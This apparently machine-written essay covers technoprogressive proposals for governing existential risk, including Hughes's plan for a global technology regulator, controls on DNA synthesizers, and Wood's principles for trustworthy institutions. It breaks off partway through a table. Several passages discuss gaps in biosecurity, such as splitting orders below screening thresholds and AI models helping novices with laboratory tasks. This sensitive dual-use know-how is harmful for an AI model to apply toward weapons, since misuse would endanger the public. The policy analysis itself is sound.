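# Technoprogressive proposals for governing existential risk from new technology

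## What technoprogressives believe and how the movement formed

Technoprogressivism is the political view that new technology can free people from illness, drudgery and want, provided that democratic governments regulate it and everyone shares the benefits. It took shape in the 2000s, largely on the left of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to take people beyond their present physical and mental limits. Its best-known advocates today are James Hughes, an American sociologist and bioethicist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), and David Wood, a British futurist who chairs the discussion group London Futurists. Both want public institutions that operate across borders, because they believe some emerging technologies could do harm on a scale that no national government can prevent alone.

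### What the two commitments rule out

IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology* states that innovations can be "profoundly empowering and emancipatory" if democracies regulate them openly for safety and efficacy and everyone has fair access to them. In IEET's 2021 *Letter from the Executive Director*, Hughes rejected both "whiz-bang feudalism", in which a few people own the advanced machines, and "primitive communism", in which people are equal but have almost no machines.

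Technoprogressives differ from libertarian transhumanists in demanding democratic control. Both hope for longer lives and smarter machines, but the libertarians expect markets to deliver them. Dale Carrico, an American scholar of rhetoric who gave "technoprogressive" its first extended definition, thought the libertarians had more in common with religious conservatives than either side would admit. His *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005) argued that market enthusiasts treat the market as a fact of nature, much as conservatives treat the unmodified body, and that both appeals to nature take decisions away from the people who will live with the results. Hughes worried more about the influence of money, and the abstract of his Paris talk, IEET's *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014), promised an agenda to counter "the hegemony of billionaires, neoreactionaries, and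 corporations" among transhumanists. By 2026, that influence had reached government. *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace?* (2026), from the Dutch foreign-policy institute Clingendael, described a small network of American technology leaders who had moved from lobbying the state to working inside it and who saw democratic oversight as an obstacle.

The commitment to technological progress excludes those whom technoprogressives call bioconservatives, who oppose genetic, prosthetic or cognitive modification of human beings, usually in defence of what is natural. The standard examples are Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who argued in Washington in the early 2000s that enhancement threatened human nature, though some environmentalists on the left took a similar position. Carrico replied that fairness, education and a wider culture of rights are desirable but inadequate without the science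 to put them into effect. He also saw common ground, since reasonable people in both camps oppose technology that is unsafe, unfair or imposed without consent.

Support for technological progress in general does not settle which technologies to support, and AI has made this awkward. When Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed restricting the construction of AI data centres in the United States, the hosts of IEET's podcast, Technoprogressive Hub, called opposition to AI "Luddite, not technoprogressive" in their April 2026 episode notes. They added that some Luddite positioning might be needed to get the left to back good AI regulation. Six months later, *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) defended the gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings and opposed creating "completely alien machine minds". A technoprogressive can therefore want a given technology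 stopped, but not because it is new or unnatural.

### Dangers that cross borders

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. The essay *The vital foundation* (Wood, September 2026) lists among current dangers nuclear arsenals, a bioengineered pathogen far deadlier than Covid, and loss of control to a superintelligent AI. Not every danger on such a list would be existential, since a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave civilisation able to recover. Technoprogressives often use "catastrophic" and "existential" without distinguishing them. This may not matter much for designing institutions, because both kinds of risk involve the same laboratories and inspections.

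Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and destructive purposes. Methods for studying a virus to make a vaccine can also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Wood calls nearly all technologies "two-edged swords", so he argues against simply speeding up the good ones and leaving the bad ones alone. He says that even well-meant projects drift towards other goals under pressure for quick revenue or for weapons. Rules therefore have to keep applying once a technology is in use, and they have to track who holds it.

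Countries developing the same risky technology also face a coordination problem. In a simple example with five countries, one that skips safety work gains a lead worth *b*, or avoids falling behind by that much, but adds an expected harm of *c* to each of the five, including itself. Skipping benefits a country whenever *b* is larger than *c*, whatever the others do. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, every country therefore skips the safety work. Their gains then cancel because nobody is ahead, and each country bears an expected harm of 5, which they would have avoided if all had done the safety work. A country that did the work alone would be even worse off, with an expected harm of 4 from the others and a loss of 3 from falling behind.

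The same arithmetic applies to firms, and Wood includes arms races and the competitive pressure on AI laboratories among his examples of failed incentives. This is why technoprogressives consider good national laws insufficient. A government that restrains only its own developers bears the disadvantages of that restraint but removes only its own part of the danger. An agreement has to bind all the rivals, and each must be able to check that the others are keeping it. The argument assumes that the parties roughly agree about *c*. Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero sees no need to coordinate, and much of the disagreement with those who want to accelerate AI is about the size of that number.

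### Carrico's version

Carrico's 2005 essay already set out a political programme that included a basic income, universal healthcare with a right to modify or not modify one's own body, and democratic world federalism. He argued for world federalism because "planetary problems demand planetary governance" and only democratic government is legitimate. In his view, voluntary organisations could not govern globally because they represent no electorate, and existing states could not because climate change and weapons proliferation cross their borders. He wanted global bodies to raise progressive taxes and earn the right to do so through representation. He did not insist on one route to this system, which he thought might come through reform of the United Nations, the International Criminal Court and the International Labour Organization, through popular movements, or through some mixture.

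He paired this with a "proportionate precautionary principle", under which anyone who wants to impose a risk must meet a burden of justification that increases with how grave the relevant scientific consensus considers the risk. The same burden falls on anyone who declines to relieve an existing harm, so the principle can require building things as well as stopping them. His examples included a defence against asteroids and the tracking of pandemics. He held that everyone with a stake should take part in the assessment.

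Carrico was also answering Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had proposed relinquishment, which meant deliberately abandoning lines of research too dangerous to pursue. Critics usually objected that nobody could enforce a ban and that less scrupulous people would take over the work. Carrico thought this objection had some force but was not decisive, since laws against murder also fail to prevent every murder. If relinquishment were humanity's only hope, he argued, people would be obliged to attempt it. He rejected it mainly because the world would forgo the medicine, food and energy that the research could provide. He thought leaving everything to the market was no better, because that too would abandon development to the "least accountable forces on offer". His slogan was therefore regulation between relinquishment and resignation, which still fairly describes the technoprogressive position.

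Carrico would not call himself a transhumanist, and in 2009 he broke publicly with Hughes over the link between transhumanism and technoprogressivism. Hughes had defined technoprogressivism as the "left-of-center varieties of techno-optimism and transhumanism". Carrico (2009), in *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult*, replied that very few transhumanists supported a basic income, while an overwhelming majority believed in some version of the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence and transform everything. He said Hughes was presenting the fringe of the movement as its substance. Carrico used "technoprogressive" to mean ordinary progressive politics applied to technology, and he thought most talk of superhuman machines was hyperbolic.

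Hughes and Carrico each got something wrong. Hughes believed that worry about catastrophic technology had already weakened the anti-statist right within transhumanism. That seems odd now that techno-libertarians have some power in Washington. Carrico had put strong AI on a list of "idealized non-existing" devices, and a politics built on that assumption would have had little to offer on strong AI, which has since become the movement's most pressing case.

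### The institute and the Paris declaration

Hughes and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later known for his work on existential risk, founded IEET in 2004. Hughes has described it as a left-of-centre think tank working alongside the World Transhumanist Association, for transhumanists who agreed "that there should be governments" and that these should be democratic. Its founders kept the word "transhumanism" out of the name so that outside scholars could take part without the stigma.

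Reducing catastrophic risk was one of IEET's five original programmes, but it did not last. In a letter to supporters (IEET, 2016), Hughes explained that the agenda suited an organisation with a budget of millions, whereas IEET was "scraping by with a couple of tens of thousands of dollars a year". Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and several newer bodies had meanwhile put AI risk on the international agenda, and Hughes proposed to leave the subject to them and concentrate on promoting technoprogressive politics. A bequest in 2017 eased the shortage of money, but its terms directed it towards human enhancement and AI. As a result of this history, much of the detailed research on existential risk came from people with no particular attachment to technoprogressive ideas about democracy and distribution.

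Transhumanists drafted the movement's common statement in November 2014, while in Paris for the Transvision conference. Amon Twyman, who took part for the Institute for Social Futurism, recalled drafting it at a salon-style meeting on the Friday night with Hughes, Wood and members of Technoprog, the French transhumanist association (Twyman, 2014, *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*). Hughes published it the next day (Hughes, 2014, *Technoprogressive Declaration*). Its core commitment is that "both technological progress and democracy are required" for human emancipation.

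The drafters made specific demands for much more public research into ageing, faster approval of drugs and devices, and a guaranteed income, healthcare and education for everyone. They wrote only briefly about catastrophe. They warned that technology could worsen inequality and catastrophic risks, and undertook to join the movements working to reduce existential risks, educate them about threats they did not yet take seriously, and suggest ways technology could help. They wrote a single sentence on international order: "Transnational cooperation can meet the man-made and natural threats that we face." They named no agency or treaty, although Carrico had listed the bodies he wanted to reform nine years earlier. They also did not say who would inspect laboratories, who would pay, or what would happen to a state that refused.

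Members of the movement reaffirmed the Declaration at the next Transvision, held in Brussels in November 2017, where the organisers counted participants from 20 countries. They added clarifications that discussed democracy at some length, covering periodic accountability of representatives, peaceful transfers of power, a free press and independent courts. The clarifications also called for "adaptive and agile" regulation of technology, but did not cover how countries would cooperate. Individual authors have addressed that question, mainly in Hughes's plan for a global technology regulator and Wood's tests for trustworthy institutions.

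### Revival, size and the question of the name

IEET began a new push in 2025, with a newsletter in May from what it called the Technoprogressive Hub. In IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, written after the American election of November 2024, Hughes argued that AI risk, bioweapons and nuclear weapons "make clear the need for new, stronger transnational ...". This is firmer than the Paris call for cooperation, which could mean only that governments talk to one another. But none of his six policy areas is about building such institutions, and most of the programme concerns income, ownership and public investment at home. More recently, in *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, Hughes (2026) treats the whole outlook as an update of the social-democratic tradition.

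He gave that address in London in September 2026, at a two-day conference organised by IEET and London Futurists. Hughes (2026), in *IEET News*, put attendance at 140 and reported plans for a handbook covering fifty policy topics. The movement is small. In January 2015, IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (2015) listed seven organisations and 56 named people as signatories, and several of those people were officers of the organisations. Hughes later wrote of endorsements from dozens of groups and hundreds of individuals. That is possible if signatures kept arriving, but it would still be small compared with a political party or trade union. The French association, one of the movement's stronger branches, has also struggled. A researcher embedded there told *Inverse* that he could see every day how hard its members found it to gain influence.

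Some of the ideas have spread much more widely than the label. In its May Day newsletter, IEET (2026) named the California congressman Ro Khanna and the congressional candidate Alex Bores as politicians with technoprogressive proposals, such as progressive taxes and sovereign wealth funds. The resemblance alone does not show that they got these proposals from IEET.

Their association with transhumanism has been a handicap for technoprogressives. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), the critic Émile Torres, whose early work IEET had helped to promote, compared the investor Peter Thiel's hopes for a radically transformed humanity with the aims of twentieth-century eugenicists. In his September 2026 essay, Wood listed the usual charges against transhumanists: that they are selfish libertarians, sell miracle cures, overrate science, want rule by experts, and would leave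 most people with little of the benefit. He had disputed this picture for twenty years, but wrote, "I am on the point of accepting that this battle is lost", because too many people in and around the transhumanist movement do behave that way. He preferred "technoprogressive" as a name for the socially minded, pro-democracy strand that had long existed within transhumanism.

Carrico had made much the same point in 2009, more harshly. Wood has changed the name but kept most of his aims, including longer lives and a human condition that is "better than well", so critics who object to those aims will have no reason to stop. The new name may help more with potential allies on the left, who can consider an argument about regulating dangerous technology without first deciding what they think about people living to 200.

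## James Hughes's plan for a global technology regulator

The movement's most detailed plan for enforcement predates its Declaration. Hughes (2007) set it out in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, a chapter in an academic collection on the ethics of nanotechnology. Like Carrico, he rejected Bill Joy's call for relinquishment, adding that a ban would also stop research on defences. But he agreed with Joy that engineered diseases, self-replicating machines and artificial minds could each cause a catastrophe. He proposed transnational agencies with their own powers to monitor laboratories, check that states kept their agreements, and trigger penalties for those that did not.

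Hughes argues that some kind of global regime for regulating technology is necessary, and he lists the jobs it would do. The word "regulator" makes the plan sound more finished than it is, because he does not say whether he wants one agency or several, and he offers no charter, voting rule or budget.

### From real threats to the need for enforcement

Many critics had dismissed Joy's fears as science fiction. Hughes replied that even a slight chance of such a large disaster should be taken seriously. His example is from the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior colleague, suggested risking the loss of the war rather than accepting a chance of three in a million or more. In a world of 6.6 billion people, roughly the population when Hughes was writing, that threshold means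 an expected loss of about 20,000 lives, not counting people not yet born. The physicists could settle their question by calculation, but nobody can do that for an engineered pathogen. Hughes asks how much risk is too much but doesn't offer a figure.

This leaves his first premise weaker than it looks. If the slightest chance is enough, any disaster that someone can describe would justify a global inspectorate, and the inspectors would have no way of deciding where to start. His evidence is also uneven. He could point to the Soviet biological weapons programme and to an Australian experiment that accidentally produced a mousepox virus lethal to every mouse. For nanotechnology, he relied on Robert Freitas, who estimated that runaway replicators could consume the planet's living matter in about a week, but also found that they would probably starve, burn themselves up or spread slowly enough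 for people to respond. His argument therefore depends mostly on biology. Christopher Chyba, in *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control*, a 2006 article that Hughes cites, thought the biological danger was real but warned that apocalyptic language attracts attention at first but damages credibility later.

Hughes calls codes of ethics and professional self-restraint "welcome first steps" that buy time, especially if the leading countries also restrict exports, but he thinks they are inadequate. He argues that firms and armed forces want to keep inspectors out to protect their secrets, and that investors can't make money by preventing a hypothetical apocalypse. A single state's rules also don't apply beyond its border, and often cover only part of what happens within it. The biosecurity board that the Bush administration set up in 2004, for example, dealt only with federally funded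 facilities in the United States. Alan Pearson, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, raised a similar objection in a 2007 letter about an industry plan to screen DNA orders. He asked what authority the customers would answer to, and what would happen at institutions that made their own DNA.

Self-regulation has succeeded at least once in this field. In the early 1970s, biologists restricted their own research on recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from different organisms. Chyba credits this success to the backing they sought from prestigious scientific academies. Relatively few laboratories could do the work then.

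The later history of DNA synthesis supports Hughes's case. Leading suppliers formed a consortium to check orders voluntarily, but *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, concluded that two decades of voluntary measures had not produced enough coverage. Companies that screen lose business to competitors that do not. The guide describes an order for a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome, addressed to a co-working office, that prompted no questions. It also acknowledges that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

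### Why Hughes would not wait for a disaster

Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people. Hughes gives the examples of toxic chemicals and dangerous cars, where investigators establish the harm, the public demands a law, and an agency enforces it. He would follow the same steps, but with global rules that are in place before any harm occurs: "We must create this regime before the threats emerge." Unlike an unsafe car, something that copies itself may go on doing damage long after the mistake that released it, so the first accident could be too large to learn from.

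Negotiation is also slow. According to Chyba, the speed of DNA synthesis increased more than 500-fold between 1990 and 2000. Diplomats spent most of that decade negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention but did not reach an agreement.

Political will to regulate tends to form after a disaster rather than before it. In 2006, Chyba judged that states would not agree to a global authority over pathogen research, but that opinion could change rapidly after the first engineered pandemic. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) similarly criticizes scientists for typically discussing safety after hazardous events. Hughes proposes a global movement strong enough to force governments and companies to act. He does not consider a second difficulty of acting early, which is that the regulator's founders have to guess what the threats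 will be.

### Agreements, monitoring and laboratory rules

Hughes proposed starting from existing law. States would bring genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI into their arms-control treaties and their rules on trade and the environment, then strengthen those treaties and rules. He found that much of the existing law was soft law, meaning standards without legal penalties. The Codex Alimentarius, the United Nations system's food-standards body, issues voluntary guidelines, and campaigners complained that it consulted companies far more than it consulted public-health advocates. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every state to keep weapons technology away from terrorists, but it relies on governments to report on themselves. Hughes thought most countries had not brought their domestic rules into line with such agreements.

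Hughes's example of an agreement with consequences is copyright, where intellectual-property treaties make governments police their own firms or face sanctions. That precedent may not transfer well to laboratory inspections. Exporters lose money and complain when a country tolerates piracy, but nobody suffers a visible loss when a country neglects its inspections. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, hold that existing non-proliferation agreements already govern synthetic DNA, whatever its origin or method of production. If they are right, the gap is in checking compliance rather than in the prohibitions themselves.

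The regulator's inspections would have to be more invasive than nuclear inspections. Hughes cites the weapons analyst Amy Smithson (he gives the name as Stimson), who argued that inspectors could examine biotechnology plants without exposing commercial or military secrets. But he concedes that such systems "can inevitably be deceived". He thinks even a right to inspect anywhere at any time is becoming less useful, because dangerous work in biology and nanotechnology can be done in very small facilities, which he considers an order of magnitude harder to detect than a nuclear weapons plant. He calls the idea of a facility "completely irrelevant" to AI research.

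Chyba explained that anyone building a nuclear bomb from scratch has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, and both need industrial plant that inspectors can look for. Biological weapons have no bottleneck as severe. He still thought inspection worthwhile against large state production programmes, even if it would miss a small laboratory. Hughes's concession therefore weakens his hopes of stopping terrorists more than his hopes of stopping governments.

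Hughes proposes automated global monitoring to make up for weak inspection. Satellites would look for the heat of runaway nanomachines. The World Health Organization's outbreak network would identify new diseases and help to develop vaccines. The companies and volunteers who fight computer viruses would work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to watch for machine minds. All three would detect a threat only once it was at large; an outbreak network, for example, learns of a new disease because people are ill. Early detection could save a great many lives, but it would not prevent such threats from emerging, as Hughes had set out to do. It is also hard to fund. Chyba reports that a bill to spend $35 million on disease surveillance in developing countries came before Congress in 2002, 2003 and 2005 and never passed the House.

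Prevention therefore depends on what happens inside laboratories. Hughes wants them to account for materials and specimens, keep records, and train and vet their staff, all to an international standard. The United States already has similar rules for laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes how the government inspects these laboratories and the FBI assesses everyone who works with the listed agents. Such a list cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet. Vetting is also limited because it covers only a person's past. The FBI eventually attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist who had worked for years, with official approval, at a US Army biodefence laboratory.

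### A DNA synthesiser from sale to suspicion

A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA from a digital sequence, and the smaller models fit on a laboratory bench. In 2005 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed that every machine carry an electronic locator and software that blocks dangerous sequences. Manufacturers would sell only to approved laboratories and register each machine with an international authority. Hughes adopted the whole scheme. Church has continued to campaign for controls on DNA synthesis, most recently with the protein designer David Baker in the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024).

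Suppose a university in a participating country wants to buy a benchtop machine. The manufacturer cannot ship it until the laboratory shows a licence. *Synthetic Genomics* (Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, 2007) set out the options, which included registering machines, licensing their owners, and licensing both the machines and the chemicals they consume. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, an American consortium of engineering biologists, listed the question of who would license purchases as still open. Say the health ministry issues the licence after checking the premises and the named users. The manufacturer then sends the machine's serial number, owner and address to the international register. The register now shows where this machine should be, but it has no entry for machines sold before the scheme began or in countries that stayed out.

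When a researcher submits a job to a benchtop device, the software compares the sequence with a list of dangerous ones. A list stored on the device goes out of date and a skilled user may tamper with it, while a list on a remote server requires a connection. ASPR (2022), the US health department's preparedness office, collected public comments on this choice. One federal commenter wanted data logging and user identification to be compulsory. Another, with three decades of experience in biosecurity and defence, rejected internet-connected screening as impractical and a new opening for hackers. IFP holds that modern cryptography makes it possible to screen jobs even on offline devices, but in June 2026 it could not find anyone working full-time on securing benchtop devices.

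When the software blocks a job and sends an alert, the alert alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Investigators can do their work only if the software rarely flags harmless jobs. Suppose laboratories worldwide run a million jobs a year, ten of them malicious, and the software catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one harmless job in every thousand. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of alerts will point to a real offender. If the false-alarm rate falls to one in 100,000, there will be about ten false alarms, and nearly half the alerts will be genuine.

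A national biosafety officer calls the laboratory. The job is most likely for a vaccine project or a harmless gene that resembles a dangerous one. Pearson suggested that governments approve high-risk projects in advance and that laboratories need proof of approval to obtain certain sequences. The officer could then compare the job with the approval. Suppose this laboratory has no approval and gives a poor explanation, and two days later the machine's locator stops transmitting. The transmitter may have broken, or someone may have moved the machine. The international authority asks the government to send inspectors to the last recorded position. If they find the machine and its logs intact, they can probably close the case. If the machine is gone, the ministry revokes the laboratory's licence, the police open an investigation, and suppliers stop selling the laboratory the chemicals that the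 machine needs.

A government that refuses to inspect a suspected laboratory breaches the treaty, and the case goes to whoever can order sanctions. Hughes does not say how much evidence that step would require, who would judge it, or how a wrongly accused laboratory could appeal.

Part of this scheme became American policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that benchtop machines will have to block any job that a government-verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose federal research money at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. Previous federal guidance, in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid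 Screening*, only recommended that manufacturers check sequences and customers. Drew Endy, who helped write the 2007 options, called the change real progress.

The new policy binds only people and institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding, and no international register supports it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper's report on the reaction of American specialists, noted that the rules do not cover machines already in laboratories, since manufacturers may offer to buy them back but do not have to. The biologist Kevin Esvelt pointed out that screening starts at 50 base pairs, so someone could split an order for shorter pieces among several suppliers. A register would not stop that either, because the buyer does not need a machine.

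Church's rules might still spread without the agency Hughes wanted. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening to keep American customers. IFP reports that under the previous rules, a German supplier bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. This pressure does not affect a supplier that sells only in its own country or a government that builds its own machines.

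### Publication controls and the open society

Hughes also wants national and transnational authorities to review certain kinds of research before publication and remove dangerous details. Intelligence analysts would scan journals for researchers and lines of work that might become threats. He had in mind the recent case of the 1918 influenza virus, whose genome scientists published in 2005. Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who disagreed about almost everything else, jointly condemned the decision in the *New York Times*.

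Chyba gives a better argument for review than Hughes does. Few terrorist groups will do original research, and none would submit their work for review, but they might follow steps that legitimate scientists have published. Controlling a small number of papers could therefore prevent some of the worst misuse. But publication also helps legitimate research, as when other scientists used the 1918 sequence to rebuild the virus and study why it was so deadly. Review at the manuscript stage also comes late, when the authors and their students already know the method. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* proposes earlier review, in which scientists register planned experiments and take advice from their peers before starting.

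Hughes admits that his plan raises grave questions about freedom, but he argues that open societies are also safer. The main threats, he says, come from secret military programmes and from groups hiding in closed regimes. Where people can speak freely, technicians can complain without fear of prison, trade unions can report hazards at work, residents can point out strange patterns of disease, and civic groups can investigate and publicise what they find.

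The record of biological terrorism does not fit Hughes's picture of a group sheltering under a closed regime very well. Chyba lists the 1984 food poisonings by followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an attempted anthrax attack on Tokyo by the Aum Shinrikyo cult in 1993, and the American anthrax letters of 2001. All three happened in democracies with a free press. Only al Qaeda's programme in Afghanistan, which may have been more aspiration than capability, matches the picture. Openness probably works best against an employer's negligence, which ordinary workers can see, and less well against a small group of believers. Unions in free countries also cannot see what happens inside a foreign military laboratory.

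Hughes's publication controls also undercut his argument. If officials can remove details from papers, outside scientists and campaigners lose some of the information they need to raise an alarm. They also can't tell whether officials removed a detail to keep a hazard from terrorists or to hide something embarrassing from voters. The plan to scan journals for threats depends on researchers continuing to publish, and those who expect a visit from the security services have a reason not to. Hiding methods but never a project's existence, funder or safety record would reduce this conflict, but Hughes does not make that distinction.

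IFP argues for another kind of secrecy, which is hiding which suppliers screen their orders. It compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which. In IFP's model of someone trying to buy dangerous DNA, screening by a few suppliers achieves almost nothing, protection improves quickly once coverage passes 50–60%, and 80% is a sensible target, provided the buyer cannot identify the suppliers that do not screen. The new American policy partly reveals who they are. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Grant-holders need the list to know where they may buy DNA, but anyone else can use it to see which suppliers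 are missing. A law covering every supplier would reduce that problem.

### Penalties, public funds and a tax

To back up agreements and inspections, Hughes wants "triggers for compelling enforcement mechanisms", ranging from economic sanctions to military force. The agencies' monitoring would provide the evidence. Member states would presumably supply the force through the Security Council, since he notes that governments had refused to create a supranational army. His own examples suggest that enforcement would be difficult. The United Nations could not make Sudan admit investigators to Darfur, and its weakness over Iraq helped the Bush administration justify what he calls a disastrous invasion.

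Iraq also illustrates a danger that Hughes does not discuss, which is that false evidence can lead to war. He mentions that the mobile Iraqi weapons laboratories described by the American government before the war turned out to be a fabrication, but he cites them only to show how small such a laboratory could be. If enforcement is automatic, a forged report can trigger it, but if it requires a vote, a powerful state can protect itself or an ally. Economic sanctions at least allow time to discover a mistake.

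The financial proposals are more practical. Hughes wants governments to create national and international funds for vaccines, detection systems and safer designs, because private firms will not develop defences that they may never sell. He points to BioShield, a multibillion-dollar American programme launched in 2004 to buy treatments for biological weapons. It had failed to attract drug companies because their main customer would be a government filling a stockpile. His example of public money filling such a gap is the Global Fund, which subsidises treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poor countries. Under Hughes's plan, officials would choose what to buy based on threat assessments, and they could easily prepare for the wrong threat. Chyba warned that scientists who study novel pathogens to prepare for them may convince a rival government that they are making weapons.

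Hughes expects these funds to stimulate more innovation than the regulations hold back. He observes that most twentieth-century technology came from large, regulated laboratories rather than entrepreneurs' garages. This shows that regulation and invention can coexist, but not how much more the same laboratories would have produced under lighter rules.

Hughes would pay for some of the research by taxing the firms that profit from risky technologies. He presents the American Superfund, which cleans up toxic waste sites, as a mistake to avoid because it used taxpayers' money. But for its first fifteen years Superfund drew most of its income from special taxes on oil and chemical companies, so it is a precedent for his idea. Congress let those taxes lapse in 1995 and did not restore them until the 2020s, which suggests that a levy on risk can fail if legislators let it expire.

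Setting the tax rate would also be difficult. A tax equal to the expected harm would require multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its cost, and estimates of the probability can differ by a factor of a thousand. It is easier to set the tax to cover a known budget for defensive work. Air travellers in the United States already pay a charge of this kind, which IFP puts at $5.60 per one-way trip, about 2% of the average domestic fare. Checking a DNA customer's identity costs $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. Orders typically run from $70 to $210, so a levy to cover the AI-assisted check would add less than 2% even at the low end of that range. Customers could easily afford this, though a country that didn't charge the levy could still attract business.

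### What has dated in his account of AI

Hughes called killer robots the most speculative of his three threats, and his account of them has aged the worst. He expected desktop computers to match the neural complexity of the human brain within a decade. He also thought the internet might already be complex enough for a "self-willed intelligence" to appear in it spontaneously, so he wanted virus hunters to watch for one. No mind has emerged that way, and companies build today's most capable systems deliberately, by training them on enormous numbers of specialised chips.

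Hughes's remark about facilities is therefore half wrong. The largest training runs take place in data centres with conspicuous buildings and power supplies, which an inspector could find more easily than a small biology laboratory. He is still right about what happens after training, because a finished model is a file that people can copy and run in many places. His doubts about programming a machine with fixed moral laws, like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, have also held up. He guessed that this would work about as well as moral education does with humans.

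Hughes treated biology and AI as largely separate dangers, but they have since begun to combine. IFP's guide describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on practical biology, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no substantial difference to whether participants could complete the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, but those who had it did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. The guide, whose writers helped to pay for the trial, predicts that later models will make a clear difference. Church's registry, which Hughes saw as a safeguard against dangerous biologists, would now also have to work against amateurs with capable AI assistants.

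If governments had built Hughes's monitoring system in 2007, they would have used satellites to look for nanomachines that nobody has yet made, and virus hunters to search the internet for a newly emerged machine mind. They would not have assigned anyone to count AI chips. The inspectors' legal powers and the register of synthesisers would still have been useful. A body founded before the danger is clear needs a way to change its targets without waiting a decade for another treaty, and Hughes's plan has no procedure for this.

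## David Wood's tests for trustworthy institutions

David Wood's proposals centre on the capacity for correction that Hughes's regulator lacked. He has written a list of conditions rather than a design for an agency. He argues that any agency, government, company or AI system should meet these conditions before people allow it power over dangerous technology, and should keep meeting them afterwards.

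Wood published two versions of his tests on his blog, dw2, in 2026. In *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (Wood, July 2026), he began with the usual question of who should govern. He concluded that elected politicians, appointed experts, markets, public opinion, strongmen, theocrats and advanced computer systems had all lost credibility as answers. He suggested first settling what to demand of any candidate to govern. The current version, his September essay *The vital foundation*, has two premises and thirty principles.

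### What any governor must satisfy

Governments that would never agree on whether the United Nations, a group of leading powers or a panel of scientists should control a technology might still agree that whoever controls it should give reasons and hear appeals. Wood hopes for commitments that people can accept for different reasons, without sharing a religion, an ideology or an idea of the good life. Readers can also use his list to compare plans. Hughes's global regulator would do fairly well on identifying its funding, because Hughes suggested a tax, but badly on procedural fairness, because he described no appeal for a wrongly accused laboratory.

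Hughes still starts with the question of who governs. At the London conference, a few days after Wood posted his essay, Hughes said that "the central political question is how to assert democratic control". Wood is an ally of Hughes and, according to London Futurists, a board director of his institute, but none of Wood's thirty headings contains the word "democracy". Wood asks for "accountable human institutions" and for decisions that combine democratic legitimacy with relevant competence. A one-party state could agree to these terms more easily than to the Paris declaration. It could also claim to comply while its citizens had no real vote, unless the other signatories insisted on a strict reading of "accountable".

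Wood arrives at a list of ethical commitments by asking what each kind of remedy depends on. Technology needs governance, and governance needs institutions with real force. Institutions such as the United Nations resist reform unless an organised movement pushes them, and a movement needs a story to hold it together. Because stories can blind people, he wants ethical limits on the story. He reports that audiences often resist this last step because they see ethicists as scolds or as naive about power. He replies that wise principles are "the foundation of collective sustainable self-interest".

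Agreement on the whole list may be harder to reach than Wood hopes. Some of the principles come from transhumanism, such as protecting anyone who wants to go on living from involuntary death, as far as is reasonably achievable. He also argues that religion is no longer credible as an indisputable authority on ethics, a claim many of the people he wants to persuade would reject. People can support an inspectorate for dangerous laboratories without holding either view. The parts on evidence, power and caution could probably win wider support if he offered them separately.

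### Two premises and thirty principles

Wood's premises are that emerging technology could transform human life, for better or worse, and that human flourishing also depends on culture, institutions and shared beliefs. He directs the first against people who dismiss all talk of rapid change as hype, and the second against people who expect technology to solve problems of power by itself. He groups his principles under four questions.

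| Category | Question | What the principles ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (7) | Which interests and outcomes should matter? | Steer technology towards sustainable flourishing; respect different ideas of a good life; preserve people's agency; share gains broadly and promptly; treat no group as expendable; protect the option of continued life; consider any being that can suffer |
| Evidence (8) | How should people decide what to believe? | Base trust on track record; expose assumptions; disclose conflicts of interest; encourage exploration and dissent; protect whistleblowers; value relevant competence; compare predictions with outcomes; allow for biased reasoning |
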